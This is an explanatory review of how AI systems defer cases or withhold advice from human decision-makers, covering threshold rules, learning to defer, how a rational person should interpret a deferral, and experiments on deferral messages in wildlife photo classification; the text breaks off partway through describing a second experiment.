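# Telling decision-makers that an AI deferred a case or withheld its advice

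## How an AI defers a case and what the person can be told

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems classify only the cases on which they are likely to be right and leave the rest to a person. In breast cancer screening, for example, most X-ray examinations (mammograms) show no cancer, and *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that software take over the clear ones. The software sorts each examination as normal, suspicious or uncertain. An uncertain one goes to a radiologist, who reads it with no indication of how the software classified it.

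Telling a radiologist that the software could not classify an examination might prompt a closer look, but it might also suggest that something is wrong with the patient, or that little is wrong. Leibig and colleagues deliberately hid the software's classifications from the radiologist to avoid biasing the reading. Other designers tell the person that the software has deferred the case, and some also show its uncertain guess.

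### The threshold rule

In the simplest systems, a model gives each case a single score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the condition looks absent and 1 means that it looks present. The designer picks two cut-offs. The system answers "no" if the score is below the lower cut-off and "yes" if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, the system gives no answer and passes the case on. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, a scan that scores 0.04 counts as normal, a scan that scores 0.97 counts as suspicious, and a scan that scores 0.55 goes to a person. Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for any design in which a model answers only some cases.

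One of several ways to choose the cut-offs is to set a penalty for declining to answer. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that divide decisions between people and machines, gives a standard version in which a correct answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining has a fixed penalty R. If R is 0.1 and the model has an 8% chance of being wrong, answering has an average penalty of 0.08, so the system should answer. At a 20% chance of error, it should decline. When the scores are accurate probabilities, setting R to 0.1 gives exactly the cut-offs 0.1 and 0.9.

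The cut-offs for deferring a case can also be chosen to limit people's workload. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) searched for the pair of cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy while sending people no more than a set share of cases. They used wildlife photographs, many of them empty, and set the share at 1%. They estimated that this would leave about 1,000 images a month for human review instead of about 109,000.

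Leibig and colleagues instead started from how much error they would tolerate. In their main configuration, they set the lower cut-off so that 97% of known cancers scored above it, and the software then correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations from two screening sites that were not in its training data. Relaxing the requirement to 95% raised that figure to 73.8%, and tightening it to 99% lowered the figure to 44.5%. The deferred set, meaning all the cases the system passes to people, therefore depends partly on somebody's decision about cost, workload or risk. The same scan could go to a radiologist in one clinic but not in another that runs identical software.

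A middling score is also only one sign of trouble. Punzi and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", from novel ones, which differ markedly from anything in the training data. A novel case can still get a score near 0 or 1, because ordinary training gives a model no way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Catching it may require a separate check against the training data. "The software was unsure" might therefore mean that the shadow on the scan is borderline or that the scan came from an unfamiliar machine, and the person reading the scan should respond differently to each.

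### Learning to defer

Using a fixed penalty R for deferring assumes that the person is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) challenges this assumption with a hypothetical model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. The threshold rule sends those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The model should also defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest when the doctor knows an illness well.

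Their alternative, learning to defer, trains a model to choose between answering and passing the case on, given how well each party is likely to do. In the formula that training minimises, the person's expected error on the particular case replaces the fixed price. Madras and colleagues showed that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected error never varies. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule compactly. The system defers when

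P(person is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person gets such cases right 60% of the time, the model answers. If the model's answer has a 90% chance of being right but the person gets such cases right 95% of the time, the model defers the case to the person.

People can outperform a good model because they often have information it lacks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) mentions information that privacy rules keep from the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency triage, where a physician hears the patient's history and may learn that the patient takes blood thinners, which a standard risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding leaves out.

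The message "the model deferred" can therefore mean different things in different systems. Under the threshold rule, it means that the model's score fell in the uncertain band. If the system uses learning to defer, the message means that the designers' estimates favoured the person over the model, which can happen even when the case is easy for both.

### Deferral and abstention

In the systems described so far, either the machine or the person decides a given case, never both. Deferral in the strict sense means that the AI gives no decision and the person makes the only one. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes a current proposal of this form for British hospitals, in which software would report normal chest X-rays with no human input, though clinicians could still request a radiologist's review.

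Under abstention, the person decides every case, and the AI gives advice on some and withholds it on others. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), participants estimated the risk that a criminal defendant would break the terms of release if released before trial. Each participant first entered an unaided estimate. A second model then predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was likely to be more accurate than the participant's. The advice appeared only if so, which happened in 37.0% of predictions. Otherwise the first estimate stood. Because participants had already given an estimate, the lack of advice could not affect it, though it might affect later ones. If people look at the screen before deciding, the lack of advice could also affect their current decision.

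Mammography software that Leibig and colleagues had simulated as deferring cases came closer to abstaining in daily use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a later version of it at 12 German sites. The software tagged examinations with low scores as "normal", but radiologists still read them. For examinations with very high scores it raised an alert, but only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The cut-offs were set to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and raise an alert for 1.5%, which leaves somewhat under 40% with neither. A radiologist who knew the system could still infer from a missing tag that the software had not found the examination clearly normal.

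Researchers use these terms loosely. Bondi and colleagues call several of these designs selective prediction, and Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, treat "AI deferral" as another name for it, although the clinicians they studied made every treatment decision themselves. The distinction between deferring a case and withholding advice is still worth keeping, because a person who receives a deferred case may never see the cases that the machine settled, whereas a person who works with an abstaining adviser can see when advice is given and when it is withheld.

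### What can appear on the screen

When an AI leaves a case to a person, the designer must decide whether to announce the deferral and whether to show the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues tested all four combinations in an experiment with wildlife photographs. The first screen shows only the image. The second adds a deferral message, a notice that the AI deferred or abstained on this case; theirs read "AI model deferred." The third shows the image with the prediction, for instance that no animal is present, but doesn't indicate that the system rated the prediction unreliable. The fourth shows the image with both the message and the prediction.

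Showing only the deferral message gives the person a warning but no answer to rely on. Showing the prediction as well may give them useful information, even if the prediction is shaky, and the message gives them grounds to discount it. The concern with showing any prediction is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or its lack of output, when one's own examination would have led to a better decision.

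When an AI gives no output on a case and no notice explains why, how a person interprets the bare screen depends on what they already know about the system. One person might take it for a fault and another for an all-clear, while a third, whose training covered the cut-offs, might correctly read it as uncertainty. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) make this point about abstention in general in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They distinguish the policy that governs when an AI withholds advice from the "user-facing" regime, which includes the explanation users receive and their experience of advice appearing and not appearing. Users, they argue, interpret each abstention through the rationale they have heard. A notice on the individual case and a general briefing about the system are therefore separate choices, and a study that varies the notice has usually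 settled on one version of the briefing.

Deferral is harder to interpret when one patient calls for several judgements, because the AI may withhold only some of them. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital patients had acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of the three. The software scored each cause from 0 to 100 and could withhold some scores while displaying others. A clinician might therefore see heart failure marked as likely and COPD as unlikely, with the words "the model defers to you" in place of the pneumonia score. The missing score leaves open whether the patient has pneumonia, but because it appears beside two definite answers, a clinician could easily take it to mean that the software found no pneumonia. To guard against that reading, the researchers had participants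 confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

### The assumption that people behave as before

Most evaluations of these systems never show anyone a message. The researcher runs the model on an archive of cases with known outcomes, each with an answer that a person gave in the ordinary way. The researcher then counts the model's answer in cases where it would have answered, and the recorded human answer in cases where it would have deferred. The accuracy of these combined answers serves as an estimate of the team's accuracy.

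In an invented example, the software answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right. In archived decisions, people got 80% of the other 200 right, which adds 160 correct answers and brings the team's accuracy to 92%. The software would have got 75% of those 200 right, for an accuracy of 91% by itself, so sharing the work looks worthwhile. But if people get only 70% right when they know a case was deferred, the team's accuracy falls to 90%, which is worse than the software alone. If knowing instead raises their accuracy to 90%, the team reaches 94%.

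The mammography study used this method. On examinations from the two new sites, Leibig and colleagues found that the combined system caught 89.8% of cancers (its sensitivity), against 87.2% for the radiologist alone, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women (its specificity), against 93.4%. It therefore produced fewer false negatives (missed cancers) and fewer false positives (healthy women flagged as having cancer). The software by itself was worse than the radiologists on both measures. However, every human decision in the calculation came from routine practice without AI, and the researchers acknowledged that only a prospective study could show how the approach affects radiologists' decisions.

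Jabbour and colleagues state the assumption that a person who learns that the AI has abstained will decide as though no AI were involved. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a version common in learning to defer, that human performance does not depend on which cases the system passes on. This version dates from the beginnings of that field, when Madras and colleagues modelled the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Researchers have decent reasons for the assumption, since archived data is cheap, a simulation harms no patients, and one set of recorded answers lets them compare dozens of cut-offs. But the assumption also affects how systems are designed. Bondi and colleagues used past human labels to search for the best cut-offs, as the method requires. If people perform differently on deferred cases, those cut-offs are in the wrong place.

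Some recent work allows human performance to vary. Mou and colleagues model an expert who tires over a working day, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) ties accuracy to accumulated workload. Finding out whether performance also depends on what is on the screen requires an experiment with people.

Such experiments can make at least three comparisons. Comparing people who see a deferral message with people who get the same cases without one isolates the message's effect. Comparing people who see the message with people who work without AI tests the assumption itself. Comparing selective advice with constant advice does neither, though a hospital choosing between two products may want that comparison. The results could differ, because people might do better with a message than without one but still do worse in both cases than people who have no AI.

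The assumption could fail if people's effort changes. They might concentrate harder on a case they believe was too difficult for the software, or they might tire if they only ever get hard cases. Their confidence could change too. A clinician who thinks a case is unusually difficult may hold back from a treatment, or order another test, when the same evidence would otherwise have been enough to treat.

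Telling someone that the AI deferred can also affect their decision by changing what they believe about the case. They might take the deferral as a sign that the disease is present, or absent. Whether they are right depends on the base rate among deferred cases, which is the share of those cases that are positive. Pesenti and colleagues imagine an airport screener who receives bag after bag containing a pointed but harmless object, learns to let pointed objects through, and then receives a bag with a dangerous one.

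Finally, withholding advice in some cases may affect how much people trust later advice. They may find the adviser more credible when it does give advice, or merely unreliable. An archive of past answers cannot be used to measure this effect, because the people who gave those answers had no adviser.

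## What a deferral or a silence should tell a rational person

Someone who knows how the AI sorts its cases can calculate how much a deferral should change their estimate. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The AI clears 780 patients, 10 of whom are ill. It flags 70 as probably ill, and 60 of them are. It is unsure about the other 150, of whom 30 are ill.

A doctor who knows these figures and learns that the AI deferred a patient should start from a 20% chance of disease (30 in 150). The clinic's base rate is 10%, so a deferral here is mild evidence of illness. In a clinic where 60% of patients have the disease, a deferral could be mild evidence of health, because the AI defers patients with middling scores, and a middling score there may well mean a lower chance of disease than average.

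### The same blank screen under two rules

Suppose instead that the clinic's software has no deferral message and only marks patients it classes as probably ill. The unmarked patients are the 780 it would have cleared plus the 150 uncertain cases. Of these 930 people, 40 are ill, so an unmarked patient has a 4.3% chance of illness. A second clinic has similar patients but buys software that only marks those who look healthy. Its unmarked patients are the 70 suspected cases and the 150 uncertain ones. Of these 220 people, 90 are ill, or 41%.

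The same blank screen should more than halve a doctor's estimate in the first clinic and quadruple it in the second. A doctor who doesn't know how the cases were sorted can only start from 10%. Radiologists at the German screening sites worked with an arrangement close to the second clinic's.

The starting point still matters after the doctor has examined the patient. Suppose the examination finds a sign that appears in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Among the 150 deferred patients, 18 ill people and 24 healthy people have the sign. A deferred patient with the sign therefore has an 18 in 42 chance of being ill, or about 43%. The same calculation gives very different answers for the other groups.

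| What the doctor knows | Ill patients in the group | Chance of illness before the examination | Chance after finding the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sorting | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| The AI deferred this patient | 30 of 150 | 20% | 43% |
| No mark, from software that marks only suspected illness | 40 of 930 | 4.3% | 12% |
| No mark, from software that marks only apparent health | 90 of 220 | 41% | 68% |

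These gaps are wide enough to change the treatment. If failing to treat an ill patient is twice as bad as treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of illness is above one in three, the point where the expected harms of the two errors are equal. When a doctor finds the sign, the correct decision given what they know is to treat the patient if they know about the deferral, and not to treat if they know nothing about the sorting.

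The 43% figure depends on the sign separating ill from healthy people as well among deferred patients as among patients in general, and it may not. If the doctor notices the same faint shadow that gave the AI its middling score, treating it as new evidence counts it twice. If the sign were only twice as common in ill deferred patients as in healthy deferred ones, the figure would be 33%.

A deferral message also changes what the other screens mean. If the first clinic adds one, its 930 unmarked patients split into 150 with a message, whose chance of illness is 20%, and 780 without, whose chance is 1.3%. The doctor now has reason to worry more about the first group and much less about the second. But the words "the AI deferred" don't include these figures. The doctor has to learn them from the clinic's records or from long experience of how deferred patients turn out, and these figures change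 whenever somebody moves the cut-offs.

### Why a buyer should distrust a silent seller

Economists studying markets worked out a harsher way to interpret silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may reveal as much or as little as they like but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number.

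Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data and discloses everything.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders with private information chose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended on their expectations of what receivers would do, which were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were less sceptical about withheld information than the senders' behaviour justified. The game involved neither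 AI nor a deferral message, but it gives some reason to expect that people will infer too little from an AI's silence if nobody explains it. Feedback may not correct this in medicine, where a doctor can wait months to learn whether a patient was ill, or never find out.

But a doctor should not reason like the sceptical buyer. The apple argument works because the seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows it, anyone can check a claim for free, and a higher number earns the seller more money. Grossman concludes that the seller discloses the truth "when he knows it", but an AI that is unsure about a patient has no verdict to hide. It also earns nothing by making the patient look healthier.

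Milgrom acknowledged this limit. In that model, the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, a version in which the salesman holds a random amount of data that the buyer cannot verify. That version is closer to the doctor's position, because silence could then come from ignorance. A buyer who cannot tell ignorance from concealment has no grounds for assuming the worst, and should weigh the possible reasons for the silence by how common they are. The doctor who arrives at 4.3% for an unmarked patient does this by averaging over the patients the software would have cleared and those for whom its result was uncertain.

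Another of Milgrom's ideas applies much better to AI. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it should not change anyone's beliefs. The invented AI defers 30% of ill patients and about 13% of healthy ones. A deferral is therefore 2.25 times as likely for an ill patient, and it raises the odds of illness by the same factor, from 1:9 to 1:4. It would be neutral only if the AI deferred both groups at the same rate. Anyone who runs such a system can compare the two rates from its records once the outcomes are known.

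The company that sells the software does have motives. A vendor whose product answers only the easy cases can advertise high accuracy on them, so a hospital has reason to ask how many cases the product leaves out. That suspicion is about the product's quality, though, and doesn't make the next deferred patient any more likely to be ill.

### When advice changes the cost of being wrong

So far the AI's output has affected only what the doctor believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that a recommendation can also change what the person wants, because it makes some errors more painful than others. If so, withholding advice can help even when the advice contains useful information.

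Their main example is a judge who must either jail or release a defendant before trial. Jailing is the safe action and releasing is the risky one. The judge learns some things in the courtroom that the algorithm cannot observe, and the algorithm draws on records of past defendants that the judge has never seen. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble has a cost c₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear has a cost c₂. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should release the defendant whenever the chance of a bad outcome is no higher than

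p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless jailing, p* is 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal cost for errors that go against the algorithm's recommendation. If the judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing, and the defendant commits a crime, the judge suffers c₂ plus an extra amount Δ₂. After a recommendation to jail, the threshold for release therefore falls to

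c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂).

There may be a similar extra cost Δ₁ for needlessly jailing someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, which raises the threshold for jail after a recommendation to release. Suppose that each kind of error feels twice as bad when it contradicts the recommendation. The judge will then jail anyone whose risk is above 11% if the algorithm recommended jail, and release anyone whose risk is up to 33% if it recommended release. A defendant whose risk is 15%, after the judge has considered everything including the algorithm's opinion, should go free, but this judge will jail them if the algorithm recommended it.

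McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such costs might exist. The first is institutional. A doctor who departs from recommended practice and harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, while one who orders an unnecessary test faces, at worst, a complaint from an insurer. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face criticism, since nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved. The pressure may therefore be stronger in the cautious direction. The second reason is psychological. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people depart from rational choice, losses relative to a reference point weigh more heavily than equal gains. If the reference point is what would have happened had the person followed the recommendation, the theory implies the extra costs.

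In the model, stronger pressure always produces more compliance and never better decisions, because the person relies less on what only they know. The distortion tends to be largest in hard cases. A judge who is certain of the outcome can ignore the extra penalty for an error, but one who might be wrong either way has a strong reason to side with the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none, using a case where the extra penalties are very high and the algorithm has much less information than the person.

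A "don't know" output helps in two ways, and a toy example in the paper separates them. The judge and the algorithm each have a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm can give the judge only a recommendation, not its number. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge working alone gets 25% of cases wrong. With an algorithm that recommends jail when its number is above one half and release otherwise, the error rate falls to 12.5%. If the algorithm instead answers "don't know" whenever its number is between one third and two thirds, the error rate falls to 8.3%. The second improvement comes entirely from better information, since the judge now learns which third of the range the algorithm's number is in.

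Now suppose that a wrongful release feels three times as bad to the judge when the algorithm recommended jail. The error rate with two recommendations rises to 14.1%, because the judge jails too many people. Adding "don't know" at the same cut-offs lowers it to 9.0%, a reduction of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a judge who feels no such pressure. The reduction is larger because a judge who hears "don't know" has no recommendation to defy and can weigh the evidence normally. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the designer should then raise both cut-offs a little, so that the algorithm recommends jail less often.

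Withholding a risk score is harder to defend, because it removes information the person would otherwise have. A doctor who interprets scores correctly and feels no pressure to follow them can only do worse without them. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that a doctor who treats a high score as an instruction to order a test may do better. In a second toy example, the chance of illness is the average of the doctor's number and the algorithm's. If missing an illness feels three times as bad when the score pointed to testing, a score just above the midpoint leads the doctor to test nearly every patient, whatever the examination showed. If the software withholds the scores closest to the midpoint, the doctor relies on the examination and tests about half of those patients. As long as the withheld band is narrow, the benefit of removing the pressure to test outweighs the loss of information.

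All this assumes that a missing score is neutral, which it may not be. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the person takes a withheld score to be the average of the withheld band, and they acknowledge that this average could point to high or low risk. In the invented clinic, deferred patients have a 20% chance of illness. If missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, the threshold for treatment is also 20%, and the deferral favours neither action. If missing it is 19 times as bad, which is plausible for a cancer, the threshold is 5%, and the deferral amounts to advice to treat. A doctor who sent such a patient home and missed an illness might have to explain why they ignored that advice.

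McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that, before any recommendation appears, the designer and the decision-maker agree about how bad each error is. If they disagree, as when a hospital thinks its doctors order too few tests, the pressure to follow the software might help. The paper is theoretical, and the findings it cites in support include experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice before forming their own view, and work on bail suggesting that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. These findings fit the model, but the first could equally come from anchoring, the habit of sticking close to the first answer one sees.

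### What experiments should find if this is right

An examination is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If the treatment threshold is one in three, a doctor who starts from a 20% chance of disease should look for the sign, because finding it raises the chance to 43%. A doctor who starts from 4.3% can skip the examination, since finding the sign would raise the chance only to 12%. A deferral message should therefore make people spend more time on deferred cases and less on unmarked ones. The same reasoning would apply to a fact-checker deciding how long to spend on a claim. It would also explain how a radiologist who takes an unmarked mammogram for a clear one could read it too quickly and miss a cancer. But the prediction is weaker for learning to defer, where the message may only mean that the person is better than the model at cases of this type.

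People should usually become less confident when told that the AI deferred a case. A doctor who puts the chance of illness at 12% can be fairly sure that the patient is well, while one who puts it at 43% is much less certain. If the AI deferred that patient's case, the less confident doctor is better informed. A drop in confidence after a deferral message is therefore not a sign of harm by itself, and researchers need to compare it with how often people are right.

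The message should also shift decisions, in a direction that depends on the base rate among deferred cases. In the invented clinic, it should lead to more treatment. If doctors don't know that the 150 deferred patients were sorted, they never estimate the chance of illness above 25%, so they treat nobody and miss all 30 ill patients. Doctors who know that these patients were deferred, and that 20% of deferred patients are ill, treat the 42 with the sign. They catch 18 of the ill and treat 24 healthy people needlessly. If a missed illness counts as two points of harm and a needless treatment as one, total harm falls from 60 to 48. But the share of correct decisions also falls, from 80% to 76%. The message would look harmful in an experiment that measured only accuracy, so the split between false negatives and false positives matters as much as the total number of errors.

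If people are responding to what the deferral implies about the patient, their response should depend on the rule they have learned. Researchers could tell one group that 20% of deferred patients are ill and another that 4% are, then show both groups the same message on the same cases. The first group should treat more patients than people who see no message, and the second group should treat fewer. If both groups move the same way, they are reacting to the notice itself, perhaps with general caution. People who get no briefing should start with an estimate close to the clinic's overall base rate. If the disclosure game is any guide, they should learn to interpret deferrals only when they repeatedly find out how the cases ended.

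Testing the claim about preferences requires comparing people who always receive advice with people who receive it selectively. Comparing a deferral message with a blank screen is a weaker test, because neither group has a recommendation to defy. If advice affects only beliefs, people who interpret risk scores correctly should do at least as well when they see every score as when the software withholds the middling ones. If McLaughlin and Spiess are right, people under pressure to comply could do better with fewer scores, and the improvement should be largest where they would get into trouble for going against the software's advice and being wrong.

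## Experiments that vary only whether people are told

Two experiments isolated the effect of a deferral message by giving people cases that a model had deferred and varying whether they were told. Bondi and colleagues found that people were 3.5 percentage points more accurate at classifying wildlife photographs when the message appeared, though part of this gain may come from a feature of the experiment's design that a working system would not share. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no difference on distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects, but their result is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 3.5 points.

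### The wildlife experiment

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project whose cameras take a picture when something moves nearby. Heat and wind also set the cameras off, so about seven in ten pictures are empty. In the others, the animal can be hard to see because it is camouflaged, far away or half out of the frame. Volunteers label the pictures, and Bondi and colleagues treated their consensus as the correct answer.

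The participants were 198 people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first learned what such photographs look like, then read that an AI model would help to sort them and would sometimes defer. They practised on ten photographs with help from the model, which was right about nine. Each person then judged 80 more, on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". Twenty appeared with no message, 20 with only the deferral message, 20 with only the model's prediction and 20 with both.

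The model had deferred all 80, but the researchers did not tell participants this. They had chosen the photographs so that half contained an animal and the model was right about half of those with an animal and half of those without. Someone who guessed, or who always copied the model, would therefore get 50% right on average.

| What the screen showed | No deferral message | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|
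| No prediction | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% correct | about 59% correct |

People were most accurate when they saw the deferral message without a prediction. The message raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, averaged over the screens with and without a prediction. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the screens with and without the message. The two approximate figures in the table follow from these averages. Chance would rarely produce differences this large among 198 people. But the statistical test treats the 80 photographs as fixed, so it is stronger evidence that the result would hold for other people than that it would hold for other photographs.

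### Why showing the prediction did harm

When the model was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time. That is worse than guessing, and 8.7 points lower than when people saw the photograph alone. When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. The experiment used equal numbers of photographs that the model had got right and wrong, so seeing the prediction lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points overall.

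Bondi and colleagues trace this imbalance to how often people already agreed with the model. Photographs that the model misclassifies tend to be hard for people too. When shown only the photograph, people were right about 66% of the time if the model was also right, and about 51% of the time if it was wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only the 34% of answers that people would have got wrong without it, while an incorrect prediction could spoil the 51% they would have got right.

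Correct predictions fixed about 15% of the answers participants would otherwise have got wrong, and incorrect predictions spoiled about 17% of those they would otherwise have got right. These figures suggest that participants who disagreed with the model gave way about one time in six, whether or not it was right. The model did no better than chance on these 80 photographs, so participants would do worse by replacing some of their own slightly better answers with the model's.

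Participants had some reason to trust the model because they had just seen it get nine out of ten practice photographs right. When they saw a prediction without the deferral message, they couldn't tell that it was much less reliable. They also relied on the model most when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points when people had little confidence in their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they had more. Deferral makes this reliance more of a problem because it selects the cases on which the model is least reliable, and people are often unsure about those cases too.

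The harm would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Across all the photographs the model deferred, not just the balanced sample of 80, it was right 57.7% of the time. If correct and incorrect predictions had the same effects there, the loss from showing the prediction would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Showing it would start to help once the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred photographs. A system that defers whenever its chance of being right falls below 90% could easily exceed that, so this result doesn't show that every uncertain prediction does harm.

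Adding the deferral message to the prediction made people discount the prediction, which removed most of the damage. On photographs that the model had got wrong, accuracy rose back to roughly the level of guessing. Over all photographs, though, people who saw both the message and the prediction did only slightly better than with a bare photograph, and worse than with the message alone.

Banerjee and others, in a 2024 paper cited by Pesenti and colleagues, object that a model that withholds its prediction gives the expert no help with the hardest cases. The wildlife experiment doesn't answer that objection, because its predictions contained no useful information. The objection is stronger for a model that is right about 75% of the cases it defers, where it might be better to show the prediction with an accurate figure for its reliability. Bondi and colleagues tested only a plain statement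 that the model had deferred, and they suggest that more detailed information about uncertainty might help.

### Whether people concentrated harder

Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. This would fit the theory that a person should look longer when a closer look might change their answer. But the researchers did not record how long anyone looked, and recommended that later studies do so. At least two other explanations fit the same accuracy figures.

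People may have been less careful when the message was missing. Every participant knew that the AI sometimes deferred, and saw the message on half of the photographs. A photograph without the message looked like one the model could handle, and so was probably easy, even though the model had deferred that photograph too. Readers may make a similar inference when a news story carries no warning. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, describes earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled posts more because they assume the posts have passed a fact check.

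If people did relax, part of the 3.5-point difference comes from worse performance on unmarked photographs, and the message itself helped less than it seems. A working system would not cause that loss, because it would mark either all of its deferred photographs or none. People reviewing photographs for a wildlife reserve would see only deferred ones, so every photograph would carry the same message, and a single briefing at the start could give them the same information.

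The experiment cannot show whether people did better on marked photographs, worse on unmarked ones, or both, because nobody judged the photographs before hearing about the AI. Bondi and colleagues describe people as classifying images by themselves when the screen showed no message. But those people had just learned to expect an AI's help, so their 58.4% is not a reliable estimate of how people do without AI.

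The message may also have changed which answer people favoured. In the archive of past labels, the Serengeti volunteers' mistakes were mostly missed animals. People told that the AI deferred may suspect a hidden animal and answer "animal" more readily, which would correct some of those misses even if they looked no more carefully. This would be sensible for someone who knew the base rates, since about 30% of all the photographs contain an animal but 46% of the deferred ones do.

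Overall accuracy cannot show whether people concentrated harder or became readier to answer "animal", but the two kinds of error could. Harder concentration should reduce both missed animals and false sightings, whereas a greater readiness to answer "animal" should reduce misses but increase false sightings. If people spent longer on marked photographs than a separate group who had never heard of the AI, that would greatly strengthen the case that they concentrated harder. If they spent less time on unmarked photographs than that group did, that would suggest the absence of a message had misled them.

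### What the gain is worth

A gain of 3.5 points on deferred photographs adds little to the accuracy of the whole system, because the model deferred only 1,297 of the roughly 150,000 photographs in the test set, slightly under 1%. The gain would give about 45 more correct labels, or 0.03% of the total. The model was right about 97.8% of the photographs it did not defer, which leaves about 3,300 errors that no deferral message can affect.

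A better choice of which photographs to defer could achieve more. On the set the researchers used to tune the cut-offs, an individual person was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who could always tell which of the two to rely on would have reached 99.4%.

Forty-five more correct labels is a large gain, however, compared with what deferral achieves without a message. The model alone would have classified about 748 of the 1,297 deferred photographs correctly. People who performed as the participants did when shown the photographs alone would get about 773 right, after an adjustment for how often the model is right about deferred photographs in general. Deferral without a message would therefore add only about 25 correct labels, and including the message would raise that to about 70. These are rough estimates. The participants were newcomers with a few minutes of training,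 and experienced volunteers might do considerably better with or without a message.

The message also adds little reviewing time. Bondi and colleagues estimated that a difficult photograph takes five to ten seconds, so reviewing about 1,000 a month would take at most about three hours. Even if the message made people look for twice as long, it would add only about three more hours. In a system that deferred 30% of its cases, a gain of 3.5 points on those cases would add about one point overall, but the extra reviewing time would also become substantial.

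It is much less certain whether the gain would carry over to such a system. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and both did better when the deferral message appeared. The effects of the message and the prediction combined somewhat differently for them than for the paid participants, and two people are too few to show why. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their specific findings would hold for other datasets, other ways of using AI or people with different levels of expertise.

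### Photographs chosen because people do well on them

Hemmer and colleagues used a two-part model to study learning to defer. One part sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and boat. The other used past human answers to estimate whether a person would classify a photograph correctly. The system passed a photograph to a person when its confidence in the person was higher than in its own answer.

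Hemmer and colleagues randomly assigned the 196 participants, also from Prolific, to three groups. All of them practised on three photographs and then classified 20 more. The informed group read that the AI would decide whether to label each photograph itself or pass it to them. They also saw an on-screen reminder that the AI had passed them the photograph, and five extra photographs that the AI had already labelled. The uninformed group and a third group heard nothing about an AI. The uninformed group got photographs from the same deferred set as the informed group, while the third group got photographs drawn at random from the whole test set.

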